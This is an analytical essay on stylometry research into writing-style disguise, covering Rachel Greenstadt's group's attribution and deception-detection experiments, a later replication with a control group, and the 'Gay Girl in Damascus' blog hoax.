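# Rachel Greenstadt on detecting hoaxes, frauds and deception through writing style

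## What is deception in writing style, and why does it defeat authorship attribution?

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, usually by counting features such as words, letters and punctuation marks. Its main use is authorship attribution, deciding which of several candidates wrote a text by comparing its style with samples of their writing. The textbook case is the Federalist Papers, 85 anonymous late eighteenth-century essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the American Constitution. Scholars long disputed who wrote twelve of them. In the field's most cited study, Mosteller and Wallace (1964) compared the candidates' use of about thirty common words (Juola 2012, *Detecting Stylistic Deception*). Most studies since have pointed to James Madison.

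Stylistic deception means deliberately hiding one's usual writing style. Attribution depends on writers not doing this. Madison, for example, hid his name but presumably made no effort to hide his style. *Deceiving Authorship Detection Tools to Write Anonymously*, a 2011 talk by Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, described the field's old assumption that style is like a fingerprint and "you can't really change it". People with no training are in fact rather good at hiding their style, though how good is harder to say than the early experiments made it seem.

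### How attribution works

An attribution program starts with writing samples whose authors are known and turns each one into a list of numbers called features. Many of the most useful features are rates of function words, the common grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but". These words depend little on the topic, so a person uses them at fairly steady rates whether writing about tax or gardening, and hardly anyone keeps track of their own rates.

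Suppose that only two colleagues, Anna and Ben, could have written an unsigned letter. The counts below are invented.

| Uses per 1,000 words | "the" | "of" | "but" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's known writing | 70 | 40 | 3 |
| Ben's known writing | 50 | 25 | 9 |
| The unsigned letter | 52 | 27 | 8 |

Adding up the differences gives a distance of 36 between the letter and Anna's writing (18 + 13 + 5) and 5 between the letter and Ben's (2 + 2 + 1), so the method attributes the letter to Ben.

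In practice, authorship attribution uses a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new texts into categories, here one per author. A common kind, the support vector machine, treats each text as a point in a space with one dimension per feature and looks for boundaries that separate different authors' points. With hundreds of features, it can distinguish authors who could not be told apart using only three words.

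Anna and Ben form a closed candidate set, which means the answer has to be one of them. If a third colleague had written the letter, the same arithmetic would still have produced Ben's name. What counts as a good score also depends on the size of the set, since random guessing among ten candidates is right one time in ten.

If Ben expects the comparison and changes his style, the letter might instead have 66 uses of "the", 36 of "of" and 4 of "but". The distance to Ben's known writing then rises to 32 and the distance to Anna's falls to 9, so the method attributes the letter to Anna. The arithmetic is still correct, but it compares a letter in which Ben deliberately changed his style with samples he wrote without thinking about style. In a closed set of candidates, disguise can therefore protect the writer and also put the blame on somebody else.

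### The Drexel experiments

Rachel Greenstadt, a computer scientist with a Harvard doctorate, founded the Privacy, Security, and Automation Laboratory at Drexel University in 2008, according to her Computing Research Association biography. She is now a professor at NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school. Her laboratory released JStylo, a program for identifying authors, and Anonymouth, a program for helping them avoid identification. In Drexel University's *Engineers release authorship software*, Greenstadt said that people who want to speak anonymously "need to know how to be safe" and whether they might be identified through stylometry. In the same announcement, Michael Brennan, then her doctoral student, instead emphasised exposing deceptive authors, such as the American man behind the blog "A Gay Girl in Damascus". In Harvard SEAS's *Q&A with Rachel Greenstadt '07 (Ph.D.)*,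 Greenstadt said she was motivated more broadly by an interest in how data that is easy to store and analyse shifts power between large organisations and individuals.

In *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques* (2009), Brennan and Greenstadt tested what happens when ordinary people try to defeat authorship attribution. The question mattered in practice because courts in Britain, the United States and Australia were using stylometric evidence. Each participant submitted about 5,000 words of existing formal prose, such as school essays and work reports, and then wrote two new 500-word passages.

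Participants wrote one passage using obfuscation, which means disguising one's own style without copying a particular author. They described their neighbourhood to a friend who had never been there. They wrote the other using imitation, which means copying a specific author's style. After reading 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*, they narrated their own day in the third person in McCarthy's style, starting from getting out of bed. They always wrote the obfuscated passage first, because Brennan and Greenstadt worried that it would otherwise turn into a second McCarthy imitation.

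The article reports fifteen participants, but later work on the same material refers to twelve. Juola and Vescovi (2011) explain in *Analyzing Stylometric Approaches to Author Obfuscation* that Brennan and Greenstadt could get permission to publish only twelve of the fifteen sets of essays.

Brennan and Greenstadt tested three attribution methods on random groups of two to five authors. One compared word lengths, letters and punctuation, another fed simple measures such as sentence length to a neural network, and the third used the writer's choice of synonyms. On undisguised writing they were right about 95%, 78.5% and 92% of the time. On the obfuscated passages all three were roughly as accurate as guessing. On the imitations they did worse than guessing, averaging under 5%, because when McCarthy was among the candidates they attributed between 68% and 91% of those passages to him, depending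 on the method. Participants had spent about 30 to 40 minutes on the disguises, and many said afterwards that they had "dumbed down" their prose with shorter sentences and plainer words.

Juola and Vescovi looked beyond these three methods, trying 1,080 combinations of features and techniques on the twelve published sets, but none did significantly better than chance. On average, they named the right author of an obfuscated essay 9.9% of the time, against 8.3% for guessing. The best got five essays out of twelve, but with that many attempts one or two such scores could easily come from luck. Methods that counted sequences of three letters averaged 21%, a hint that they may hold up better against disguise. Juola and Vescovi sensibly suggested that this is because it is easy to pick different words but very hard to control how often particular letters follow one another.

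Twelve or fifteen acquaintances of a research group are weak evidence for a general claim. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Stylometry* with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Of 100 submissions, 45 followed the instructions. These writers each supplied at least 6,500 words of existing prose and did the same two exercises, except that the neighbourhood description was now part of an imaginary college application. The team then drew 1,000 random candidate sets at each of eight sizes, from 5 authors to 40, so that no result depended on one lucky grouping.

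The most accurate method paired a support vector machine with 557 features, of which 403 were function words. The article presents its main results as graphs, but *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) reports that with forty authors, precision (here, the share of attributions that were right) fell from over 80% to under 10% on obfuscated passages. Imitation again both hid the real author and framed another, with up to 67% of the imitations passing as McCarthy's.

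The support vector machine stayed above chance on obfuscated text at every group size, although Brennan and colleagues concluded that obfuscation left every method no better than guessing, which succeeds 2.5% of the time among forty people. The support vector machine was also about half as likely as the other methods to mistake an imitation of McCarthy for his own writing. Brennan and colleagues noticed that the methods repeatedly attributed other people's obfuscated passages to certain participants, apparently because those participants' ordinary style resembled the generic style others adopt when trying to hide their own.

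### A replication with a control group

The drop from over 80% to under 10% is based on a flawed comparison, because the disguised essays are compared with a different kind of text and nobody in the study wrote the same kind of essay without a disguise.

The 80% came from cross-validation on the old prose. The researchers divided each author's passages into ten parts, trained the classifier on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been tested. The passages were pieces of about 500 words cut from a handful of documents per person. If someone submitted three papers on marine biology, the same vocabulary would appear in both the training and test pieces, and a classifier can use that as readily as style. The disguised essays were newly written, about neighbourhoods and daily routines, and differed in kind from school and office prose, so the classifier could not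 rely on the same overlap. Accuracy would therefore have fallen somewhat even if nobody had disguised their style.

*Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (Wang, Juola and Riddell, 2026) measured how much. They first reran the analysis on the original 45 writers and found the same sharp drop in accuracy, from 82.1% with forty candidates. In spring 2019 they collected new writing, again through Mechanical Turk. This time they assigned people at random: 27 to obfuscate, 17 to imitate McCarthy, and 21 to a control group with no instructions about style. Each person wrote one essay of about 500 words about their neighbourhood. The table gives the share of essays that the support vector machine attributed correctly.

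| Candidates | Guessing | Control | Imitation | Obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 48.9% | 34.5% | 29.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 36.6% | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| 15 | 6.7% | 32.3% | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| 20 | 5% | 30.2% | – | 4.3% |

(With 17 imitators there could be no set of twenty.)

Disguise makes attribution less accurate. With ten candidates, attribution was right for 37% of the control essays, 22% of the imitations and 14% of the obfuscations, so imitation lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points and obfuscation by about 23. With twenty candidates, obfuscation lowered accuracy to slightly below chance. The 2012 comparison overstated the effect of disguise because it measured it against the cross-validated score, and much of the drop from that score came from the change of subject and setting.

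The two disguises also changed rank. Imitation had lowered the support vector machine's accuracy more than obfuscation in the earlier data, but obfuscation lowered it more here. The earlier design could not show which disguise works better, because every imitation was a third-person account of a day and every obfuscation described a neighbourhood. Wang and colleagues suspect that McCarthy's style may be easier to imitate when narrating a day, or that the participants differed in skill. They also ran the control essays through Google Translate into Japanese and back, which lowered accuracy with ten candidates to 23.6%, nearly as low as imitation did.

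The exact figures call for some caution because the groups were small. Every difference from the control group passed the team's significance test, but the 1,000 candidate sets at each size all came from the same 17 to 27 people, so the repeated draws smoothed the average without adding new writers. The direction of the result is still convincing, since it appears at every candidate set size and agrees with two earlier experiments.

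The control group's score may be the most sobering number in the table. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that reported over 90% accuracy among fifty candidates, but their own classifier was only 30% accurate on honest essays with twenty candidates. That is six times better than guessing, but far too low to identify a writer reliably.

Brennan and colleagues used a scenario to explain why this matters. Alice works at a company of about 100 people and publishes an anonymous letter about harassment and unpaid overtime. Bob, the employer, gathers 6,500 words of each employee's reports and emails, runs a stylometry system, and concludes with over 90% probability that Alice wrote the letter. He could easily get the samples, since employers already hold plenty of their staff's memoranda, emails and work reports, according to *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023). But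 the 90% figure is doubtful, because an open letter differs from office email in subject and tone, much as the control essays differed from their writers' earlier prose. Bob should expect a far less certain answer. If he acted on the result anyway, he could easily punish the wrong person, especially if Alice had disguised her style.

### Disguise is not lying

If Alice writes Bob a truthful letter in a false voice, she deceives him only about who wrote it. Juola also separates deception in content from deception in style, and adds the case of a criminal who writes a false confession to incriminate somebody else, which involves both. A swindler who writes to victims in his everyday style is deceiving them only through content. Contestants in a parody competition disguise their style, but they don't want to fool anyone.

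A disguised style is therefore not evidence that a text is false. In *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online* (2012), Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt write that "stylistic deception is not lying", although they suspected that the two might affect language in similar ways, because hiding anything takes extra mental effort. Juola compares a disguised text to a murder weapon that has been wiped clean of fingerprints, where the wiping is easy to see and is itself meaningful. Unlike Bob, Afroz and colleagues asked whether the disguise could be detected even if the author could not be identified. The classifier they built to detect it scored 96.6% on laboratory essays.

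## How does the 2012 detector work, and what did it find?

Afroz and colleagues pooled disguised essays by dozens of people with samples of their ordinary writing, and trained a single classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier models disguise in general, so anyone can apply it to an anonymous text without having a suspect in mind. By contrast, an attribution program needs writing samples from every suspect because it models each candidate author separately. The detector works only if different people disguise their style in similar ways, which is not obvious, since one person might use slang and another legal jargon.

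Pearl and Steyvers (2012), in *Detecting authorship deception*, took a different approach and modelled a single author. They compared the twelve imitations of Cormac McCarthy from the 2009 experiment with about 80,000 words of his own prose, using 81 measurements of style. Their program separated the imitations from McCarthy's writing without error, as did five standard algorithms. The imitators had changed their sentence length and use of verbs, but not by enough, and their vocabulary stayed more varied than his. However, the program only tested whether McCarthy wrote a passage, so it would presumably have rejected a participant's undisguised essay too. An investigator must also guess whom the writer is copying before using this method, so it doesn't apply to obfuscation, in which the writer isn't copying anyone in particular.

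### Why disguise might leave traces

Afroz and colleagues had two psychological reasons to expect a common pattern. The first was the Undeutsch hypothesis, from statement analysis, which holds that accounts of real experience have characteristics that invented accounts usually lack. The second was that the mental effort of hiding something often causes small changes in behaviour, including language. Earlier research on lying had found that deceivers write fewer long sentences and use words with fewer syllables.

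The Undeutsch hypothesis fits this case poorly. The participants described their own neighbourhoods and days, so even their disguised essays drew on experience. The argument from effort fits better, because keeping up an unfamiliar style is hard whether or not the content is true.

However, when Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) surveyed studies of deceptive text in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, they found that the supposed cues to lying change from one collection of texts to the next. For instance, five studies linked deception to heavy use of first-person pronouns, and four linked it to light use. Burgoon and colleagues, whose work supplied some of the cues that Afroz's team used, ran two experiments with opposite results. Deceivers wrote longer and simpler messages in one, and shorter and more complex messages in the other, although the second result was not statistically significant.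 Gröndahl and Asokan concluded that there is no evidence that deception leaves the same trace regardless of topic. Their conclusion concerns lying more than disguise, but it is a reason to check whether any "deception" feature actually reflects the subject matter.

### From essays to labels

The data came from 68 people, 12 from the 2009 experiment and 56 recruited through Mechanical Turk. As in the attribution experiments, each person supplied formal prose they had written earlier and wrote one obfuscated essay and one imitation of McCarthy. Afroz and colleagues labeled each text as regular, imitation or obfuscation, and converted the texts into numbers in three alternative ways.

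The largest feature set was a version of Writeprints, a collection of style measurements that other researchers had designed for short online messages. Of its 707 features, 422 measured function words and parts of speech (grammatical classes such as noun or adverb), and 156 measured other properties of words, including word length and the most frequent words and phrases. The rest counted letters, letter sequences, digits, punctuation and other symbols.

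The second set had 20 features from research on lying. These included the number of words, the number of long and short sentences, words expressing certainty or doubt, emotional words, and first-, second- and third-person pronouns. The smallest set, from the 2009 attribution experiment, had nine simple measures, such as sentence length and readability scores.

The team used a support vector machine for Writeprints and a decision tree for the two smaller feature sets. A decision tree sorts a text through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether its sentences average more than fifteen words. The team had tried several other classifiers and concentrated on those that generally did best, a common practice that can slightly inflate the scores.

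They then used ten-fold cross-validation, as in the attribution experiments, and divided the texts at random without keeping each person's writing together. When the classifier was tested on one of a participant's school essays, it had therefore usually trained on other regular writing by the same person. It could classify the essay correctly partly because the training data included the same writer or subject, so honest writing by someone not in the training data would be a harder test.

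### The scores

The team reported each result as an F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of texts given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of texts deserving the label that the classifier finds. The F-measure is calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and is high only when both are high. For imitation, precision was 87.2% and recall 82.9%, giving an F-measure of 85%.

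| Features and classifier | Regular | Imitation | Obfuscation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 707 Writeprints features, support vector machine | 98.0% | 85.0% | 89.5% | 96.6% |
| 20 lying-detection features, decision tree | 95.7% | 75.3% | 59.9% | 92.0% |
| 9 simple measures, decision tree | 94.5% | 48.0% | 43.0% | 89.0% |

The nine simple measures could attribute regular writing with over 90% accuracy but were poor at detecting disguise. A feature that distinguishes two writers doesn't necessarily distinguish one writer's normal style from the same writer's disguised style.

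Afroz and colleagues took the middle row as evidence that disguise and lying affect language similarly, but this seems too strong a conclusion. The lying-detection set counts third-person pronouns, and the imitation task told people to write in the third person, so the features could have worked even if the two kinds of deception were not alike. On the 12 original participants alone, the same features found only one of the 12 obfuscated essays.

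The team also wrote that obfuscation was harder to detect than imitation, because imitators all aim at one style while obfuscators can change theirs in any way. On the combined data, obfuscation was harder to detect for the two weaker feature sets, but the best detector did slightly better on obfuscation than on imitation. The results for the twelve original participants fit the team's explanation, since the Writeprints detector found ten of their twelve imitations and six of their twelve obfuscated essays.

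### What 96.6% is worth

The overall score is an average weighted by the number of texts in each class, and most of the texts were regular. The paper does not give the class sizes, but we can estimate them from its percentages. The recall figures are consistent with 82 imitations and 79 obfuscated essays, with the detector labelling 68 of each correctly. There are more essays than people, so the team may have split some essays. The averages are consistent with about 87% of all the texts being regular.

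A program that labeled every text "regular" would therefore have been right about 87% of the time. The Writeprints detector, which scored 96.6%, made between 3 and 4 errors per hundred texts, compared with about 13 for that program. This is a real improvement, but a smaller one than readers may assume if they expect guessing to score 50%. The nine simple measures, at 89%, were barely better than labeling every text "regular".

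The mix of texts matters even more outside the laboratory, where disguise is presumably much rarer. Suppose a forum has 10,000 posts, of which 100 are disguised, and suppose the detector works exactly as well there as it did on the essays. It found about 85% of disguised texts and wrongly flagged 1.5% of regular ones, so the arithmetic for the forum is:

- 85% of 100 disguised posts gives about 85 correct flags.
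- 1.5% of 9,900 regular posts gives about 149 false flags.

Only 36% of the flagged posts would be disguised. In the laboratory, about nine flags in ten were right. The detector is no worse here, but there are far more honest posts for it to wrongly flag. If one post in ten were disguised, 86% of the flags would be right. Even when most flags are wrong, a moderator could use the tool to choose which posts to read first, since reading 234 posts is much quicker than reading 10,000, but accusing the people who wrote the flagged posts would be a mistake.

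### Which features gave the disguise away

To find out which features mattered most, Afroz and colleagues ranked them by information gain ratio:

IGR(C, f) = (H(C) − H(C | f)) ÷ H(f)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(C) is the uncertainty about a text's label before looking at feature f, and H(C | f) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, so the numerator is the reduction in uncertainty from knowing f. Dividing by H(f), the uncertainty in the feature itself, stops a feature from ranking highly merely because it takes many different values.

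The division also favours rare words. In an invented set of 100 texts, half are disguised, so H(C) is 1 bit. The word "cuz" occurs in ten texts, all disguised. Knowing whether a text contains it removes 0.108 bits of uncertainty, and H(f) is 0.469, so the ratio is 0.23. Another word occurs in 35 of the disguised texts and 15 of the regular ones. It removes slightly more uncertainty, 0.119 bits, but H(f) is 1, so its ratio is 0.12. It therefore ranks far below "cuz", even though "cuz" is absent from 40 of the 50 disguised texts.

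The team measured separately how much writers changed each feature:

Change = 100 × (average in disguised texts − average in regular texts) ÷ (average in regular texts + 1)

The formula adds 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a feature never occurs in regular writing. This hardly affects the result for large quantities. If average sentence length falls from 20 words to 15, the formula gives −24%, where the true change is −25%. For rare features the effect is large. If a word's frequency rises from 0.1 uses per text to 0.3, it has tripled, but the formula gives an increase of only 18%.

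By this measure, obfuscators wrote shorter sentences and used simpler words with fewer syllables. They used more adverbs, more personal pronouns and more constructions like "there were lots of people", and fewer nouns. Imitators also used shorter sentences and words, and fewer adjectives.

Function words increased in both kinds of disguise, more so in obfuscation, and they dominated the ranking by information gain ratio. The team concluded that function words are the most effective features for detecting disguise, and suggested that changing them might be an important way to make a document anonymous. But they noticed that some function words had a high ratio despite changing very little. The formulas may explain part of this, since the ratio gives high scores to rare but informative words, while the measure of change gives little weight to changes in them.

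"Function words" is also a broad category. The team took theirs from a standard psychological dictionary, and few of the top-ranked ones are words like "the" and "of". The top-ranked words include "alot", "cuz", "tons", "thousand" and "near" for obfuscation, and "wanna", "beneath", "atop", "she" and "herself" for imitation.

### Disguise or subject matter?

Many of those words could come from the assignment. Someone describing a neighbourhood to a friend will write that the park is near the school, whatever style they adopt. Someone narrating their own day in the third person has to write "he" or "she". "Beneath" and "atop" suit a McCarthy-like landscape. "Cuz" is more ambiguous. It might be a deliberate attempt to sound less educated, or it might only reflect a casual task being compared with the writer's office reports.

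The words that became more common in obfuscated essays include "I", "my", "there", "are" and "you", which is roughly what one would expect from people told to describe where they live to a friend. All the obfuscated essays were about the writer's neighbourhood, all the imitations were about someone's day, and the regular texts covered many subjects. A program that sorted the texts by subject alone would have scored very well without detecting any disguise.

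Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt devoted a slide to this problem in their December 2011 talk, *Deceiving Authorship Detection*, and the 2012 paper lists topic detection among the possible reasons for the high score. Afroz and colleagues also accepted that the third-person instruction probably explained the extra pronouns in the imitations, and that the short sentences probably came from McCarthy. But they did not believe that subject matter greatly affected the result, and gave three reasons.

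The researchers had tested each kind of feature separately, and those unrelated to content did about as well as the content features. But their content features were the most frequent words and word sequences. Without these, the remaining features still include pronoun counts and function words such as "near", "she" and "beneath". The test shows that the detector does not depend on one group of features, but the assignment may still have influenced the other groups.

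They also cited earlier research which found that common function words are neutral about content and characteristic of the writer. This is roughly true of "the" and "of" when someone writes about different subjects in the same kind of text, but much less true when the kind of text changes. For example, in *Stylometry and pornographic novels*, Rebora and Salgaro (2026) re-examined a study that had used function words to attribute *Josephine Mutzenbacher*, an anonymous Austrian novel of 1906, to Ernst Klein. The result depended mainly on including Klein's own pornographic novels in the comparison. These overused first-person pronouns, so a similarity of genre was mistaken for evidence of authorship. Genre could likewise affect pronoun use in third-person narration and in a chatty letter about one's street.

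Their third reason was that attribution worked well on each person's regular writing even though it came from several documents with different content. But all of that writing was formal prose, and random cross-validation made the task easier. Wang and colleagues' low control-group scores suggest that moving from old prose to a new essay on a set subject changes the features substantially, even when nobody is disguising their style.

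The detector may still have been recognising disguise as well as subject matter. The simpler words and "dumbed down" sentences match what the 2009 participants said they had done on purpose, and those changes probably had some effect on the results. But the 96.6% figure combines the effect of disguise with the effect of the assignment, and the two can't be separated using the 2012 data.

### An independent test on the same essays

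Juola reached a similar result the same year with different software and a much simpler method. The software split each text into overlapping three-character sequences, so that "there" yields "the", "her" and "ere", and counted how often each occurred. It then gave each test text the label of the most similar training text, either honest or deceptive.

Juola's design was stricter in one respect because it tested the program on writers whose work it had never seen. Juola used the 12-writer collection, trained the program on nine of the writers plus McCarthy, and tested it on the other three. It correctly classified 5 of their 6 disguised essays and 22 of their 28 honest ones. A result this good would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Of the disguised essays, the program correctly classified all three imitations and missed one obfuscated essay.

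Even so, 6 of the 11 texts the test called deceptive were honest. Juola considered this largely an artefact of having so many more honest texts than disguised ones. But honest texts would outnumber disguised ones by far more on a real forum. At the same error rate of 6 in 28 honest texts, the test would wrongly flag about 2,100 of the forum's 9,900 honest posts.

Juola was most surprised that people's attempts to write differently resembled each other. For one participant's McCarthy imitation, the six most similar texts were all disguised essays by other people, and none was by McCarthy. Juola suggested that people share a fairly uniform sense of how "someone else" writes. That may be so, but the other participants had the same two assignments, and one account of getting out of bed could easily resemble another more than it resembles *The Road*. Sequences of three characters reflect words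 like "she" and "bed" as readily as they reflect style. Juola's test therefore resolves the concern about familiar writers but not the one about familiar subjects.

Separating the effect of disguise from the effect of subject requires essays on the same subject, written with and without disguise. The obfuscation and control groups that Wang and colleagues recruited for their attribution study wrote such essays. If a detector could tell the two groups apart in writers it had not seen before, the subject could not be the reason.

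## Did the method work outside the laboratory, and on the Gay Girl in Damascus hoax?

Afroz and colleagues had no such matched essays, but they tried their method on two sets of texts from outside the laboratory: prize-winning parodies and writing connected with the blog "A Gay Girl in Damascus".

### Parodies of Hemingway and Faulkner

The parodies came from the International Imitation Hemingway Competition and the Faux Faulkner Contest, whose entrants wrote up to 500 words in the style of Ernest Hemingway or William Faulkner. The team collected 33 winning entries from 2000 to 2005 and 32 excerpts from the two novelists' books. Entrants chose their own subjects, while the laboratory essays were written to shared assignments. One Hemingway parody is about a failed businessman who dreams of money, and one Faulkner parody describes Piglet from *Winnie-the-Pooh* standing motionless in a scarf.

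The Writeprints detector reached a weighted F-measure of 87.4% in ten-fold cross-validation on this collection. The percentages imply that it correctly classified 31 of the 33 parodies and 25 of 31 originals (one excerpt seems to be missing). The lying-detection features reached only 66.1%.

Afroz and colleagues treated 87.4% as considerably worse than the laboratory's 96.6%. But a program that always gave the most common answer would have scored about 87% in the laboratory (by answering "regular") and only about 52% here (by answering "parody"). The detector made roughly a quarter as many errors as that program in both cases.

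It is less clear that the contest detector learned anything about disguise. All the "regular" texts were by Hemingway and Faulkner, and the collection contains nothing the contestants wrote in their own styles. The classifier therefore learned to tell the two novelists from a group of recent parodists, much as Pearl and Steyvers's program learned to tell McCarthy from his imitators. A reference to soaring stock prices or a joke about hunting penguins could have helped it as much as any sign that a writer was disguising their style.

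The team also trained the detector on the laboratory essays and ran it on the contest texts. It labelled only 57.1% of the parodies as imitations, compared with 82.9% of the imitations in the laboratory. Afroz and colleagues took the result as evidence of an "underlying similarity among different kinds of deception". But they don't report how many of the genuine Hemingway and Faulkner excerpts the detector flagged, and the 57.1% means little without that number. If it flagged one original in ten, some signal carried over to new authors and subjects, but if it flagged half of them, it could hardly tell a parody from an original. A high rate of false alarms is a serious possibility with Hemingway, because short sentences and plain words like his were associated with disguise in the laboratory essays.

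They offered three explanations for the weaker results on the contest texts:

- The laboratory imitations all copied McCarthy, so the detector may have learned the marks of one style. The team suggested training on several imitated authors, or on the particular author if an investigator knows who it is. They also noted that imitation becomes harder to detect as the number of imitated authors grows.
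- The contest winners were more skilled and had more to gain. The laboratory participants were offered $5, while first prize in the Hemingway contest included flights to Italy and dinner for two at Harry's in Florence. In a separate attribution test, the parodies succeeded as Hemingway 84% of the time and as Faulkner 67% of the time, against 47% for the recruited imitators of McCarthy. The comparison is rough, because the paper labels these figures as precision, which depends on the mix of texts as well as on skill.
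- Part of the laboratory score may have come from detecting the topic.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the imitated author, the skill of the writers and the subject all changed at once.

### How journalists exposed "Amina"

Thomas MacMaster, a 40-year-old American studying at the University of Edinburgh, had been posting online as a Syrian-American lesbian named Amina Arraf since at least February 2006. Her early posts appeared in a Yahoo discussion group about alternate history. In NPR's *Man Behind Syrian Blogger Hoax*, MacMaster said he had written her a back story, started a novel about her and created social media profiles to give her depth. He launched the blog in early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, and eventually spent one or two hours a day on the character.

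On 6 June 2011, a post by Amina's supposed cousin announced that the Syrian police had seized her. Supporters formed "Free Amina" groups and the US State Department began looking for her, according to WVIA's *'Gay Girl In Damascus' Turns Out To Be An American Man* (2011). Journalists then found that nobody had met her. The picture in a Guardian profile showed a Londoner named Jelena Lecic, and reporters found no public records of Amina or her parents in Georgia or Virginia.

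The Electronic Intifada (2011), a news site about Palestine, traced a postal address to MacMaster. "Amina" had given the address to a member of another Yahoo group, which she ran. She had also sent photographs to Sandra Bagaria, a Canadian who exchanged about 500 emails with her over six months. NPR found that nine of the photographs matched pictures from a trip to Syria that MacMaster's wife, Britta Froelicher, had put in a public online album in 2008. The time stamps and camera settings stored in the files also matched.

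The editor of a lesbian news site, "Paula Brooks", checked the site's server logs and found that all 135 of Amina's logins had come from Edinburgh. "Amina" had earlier explained this by saying she used a proxy, a service that hides a user's location. MacMaster at first denied everything to The Washington Post, but on 12 June he confessed on the blog, calling himself "the sole author of all posts", as Mail & Guardian's *Syrian lesbian blogger turns out to be a married man* (2011) reported. On 13 June, the Post revealed that Brooks was also an invented identity, used by a retired man in Ohio.

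Stylometry played no part in exposing the hoax. Afroz and colleagues analysed the texts afterwards, when they already knew who wrote them, so their analysis could at most confirm the author's identity.

### What the detector found

The hoax was a good test of the detector's main advantage, which is that it doesn't need a suspect's writing for comparison. Until the address surfaced, investigators had no such writing to compare with the blog. The hoax was also a long-term deception, with a false voice kept up over months or years, whereas the laboratory participants had spent an hour or less on each disguise.

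The team first examined posts of about 500 words that MacMaster had written to the alternate-history group, some as himself and some as Amina. An attribution program assigned none of Amina's posts to MacMaster. Her posts stood out for their capital letters and for modal verbs such as "can" and "might", while his had longer sentences and more adjectives and adverbs. He had evidently given her a distinct voice, at least within that group.

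The detector, trained on the laboratory essays, labelled all of these posts regular. That label was correct for the posts MacMaster wrote as himself and for some articles by Froelicher, which the team included because she had been a suspect, but wrong for every post by Amina.

The team divided 142 posts from the blog into 500-word passages. The detector flagged 35 of the 248 passages, or 14%, labelling 22 as imitation and 13 as obfuscation. Afroz and colleagues dismissed these flags as a random effect because 14% was "less than the error rate".

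They do not say which error rate they meant. In the laboratory, the detector missed 14% of the obfuscated essays and 17% of the imitations, but the relevant figure is the 1.5% of honest writing that it wrongly flagged. At that rate, it would flag about four of 248 honest passages, not 35.

The excess might mean that the detector picked up some of the disguise. But the blog was a personal story told in the first person, while the regular training texts were school essays and office reports. An honest blogger writing about daily life might set off the detector just as often. The team did not test it on any honest blogs, so it is unclear whether 14% is high for a blog. Either way, the detector missed 86% of the passages MacMaster wrote as Amina.

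### Did MacMaster's own style show through?

The last test was ordinary authorship attribution with three candidates: MacMaster, "Amina" and Froelicher. The program assigned 134 of the 248 blog passages (54.03%) to MacMaster, 104 to "Amina" and 10 to Froelicher. The following table combines these totals with the detector's labels.

| Detector's label | Assigned to MacMaster | Assigned to "Amina" | Assigned to Froelicher |
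|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 119 | 84 | 10 |
| Imitation | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Obfuscation | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 134 | 104 | 10 |

The program attributed 57% of the flagged passages to "Amina", compared with 39% of the others. One might expect such a gap if the detector was responding to the false voice, but with only 35 flagged passages, it could also be chance.

Afroz and colleagues concluded that a second style is hard to maintain for a long time. They argued that long-term deception is harder for a detector to catch, because the writer has time to describe things fully and edit the text until it seems truthful, as a novelist does. But the writer's own habits eventually appear, so they thought ordinary attribution works better. Their claim about the detector makes sense, because it was supposed to work on the basis that disguise takes effort, and after five years of practice MacMaster may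 not have needed much.

The evidence that the method worked on the Gay Girl in Damascus hoax is much weaker. The team chose the candidates after the address and the photographs had pointed to the couple. With only three candidates, guessing would be right a third of the time. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* cites 55% accuracy on obfuscated essays with forty candidates, where guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. The percentage for the hoax is almost the same, but the result with forty candidates is far stronger evidence that a writer's style can survive disguise.

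The test also included no unrelated authors, so if a stranger had written the blog, the test might well have attributed much of it to MacMaster. His posts had longer sentences and more adjectives than Amina's, so descriptive prose by almost anyone could have looked more like his. Froelicher's low total fits MacMaster's statement that he wrote the blog alone, but her samples were published articles, which would probably differ from a personal blog even if she had written both.

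"Amina" was MacMaster, so in one sense the program assigned 238 of the 248 passages, or 96%, to the right man. The 54% reflects which of MacMaster's two voices each passage resembled more, and only in a comparison with his posts to a discussion group, so it is little help in establishing who wrote the blog.

That could still be evidence that MacMaster failed to keep up Amina's voice, but a change of genre would explain it too. Her voice had stayed distinct from his during her years of posting in the group, and became less so when he moved from forum posts to long, dramatic stories about life in Damascus. Wang and colleagues' control group showed that attribution can become much less accurate when people merely write a different kind of text. If MacMaster had been tiring of the voice, the share of passages attributed to him should have grown over the life of the blog, but Afroz and colleagues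 give no breakdown by date.

A better test would have included other members of the discussion group and several genuine bloggers writing about Syria. Afroz, Greenstadt and others came closer to this in a later project on an underground internet forum, where they used writing style to find accounts belonging to the same person. Gröndahl and Asokan report that the method achieved 85% precision and 82% recall. This task is more like the one an investigator would have faced with "Amina", although most people with two accounts probably try less hard than MacMaster did to sound like somebody else.

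### Does deception leave a trace at all?

Journalists caught MacMaster by checking his story against public records and using an address, photographs and login records. Gröndahl and Asokan recommend a similar approach for detecting deception in general. They found no trace of deception that holds across topics, so they argue that software should compare what texts claim, look for suspiciously similar texts, and use metadata, meaning information about a text or account beyond the words themselves.

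Their argument starts by defining deception as trying to make someone believe something that the deceiver thinks is false. The belief can be about anything, and the text need not state it. For example, someone paid to write "This hotel is excellent!" may have no idea whether it is, but they deceive readers by implying that they have stayed there. There is no obvious reason for such different acts to all affect language in the same way.

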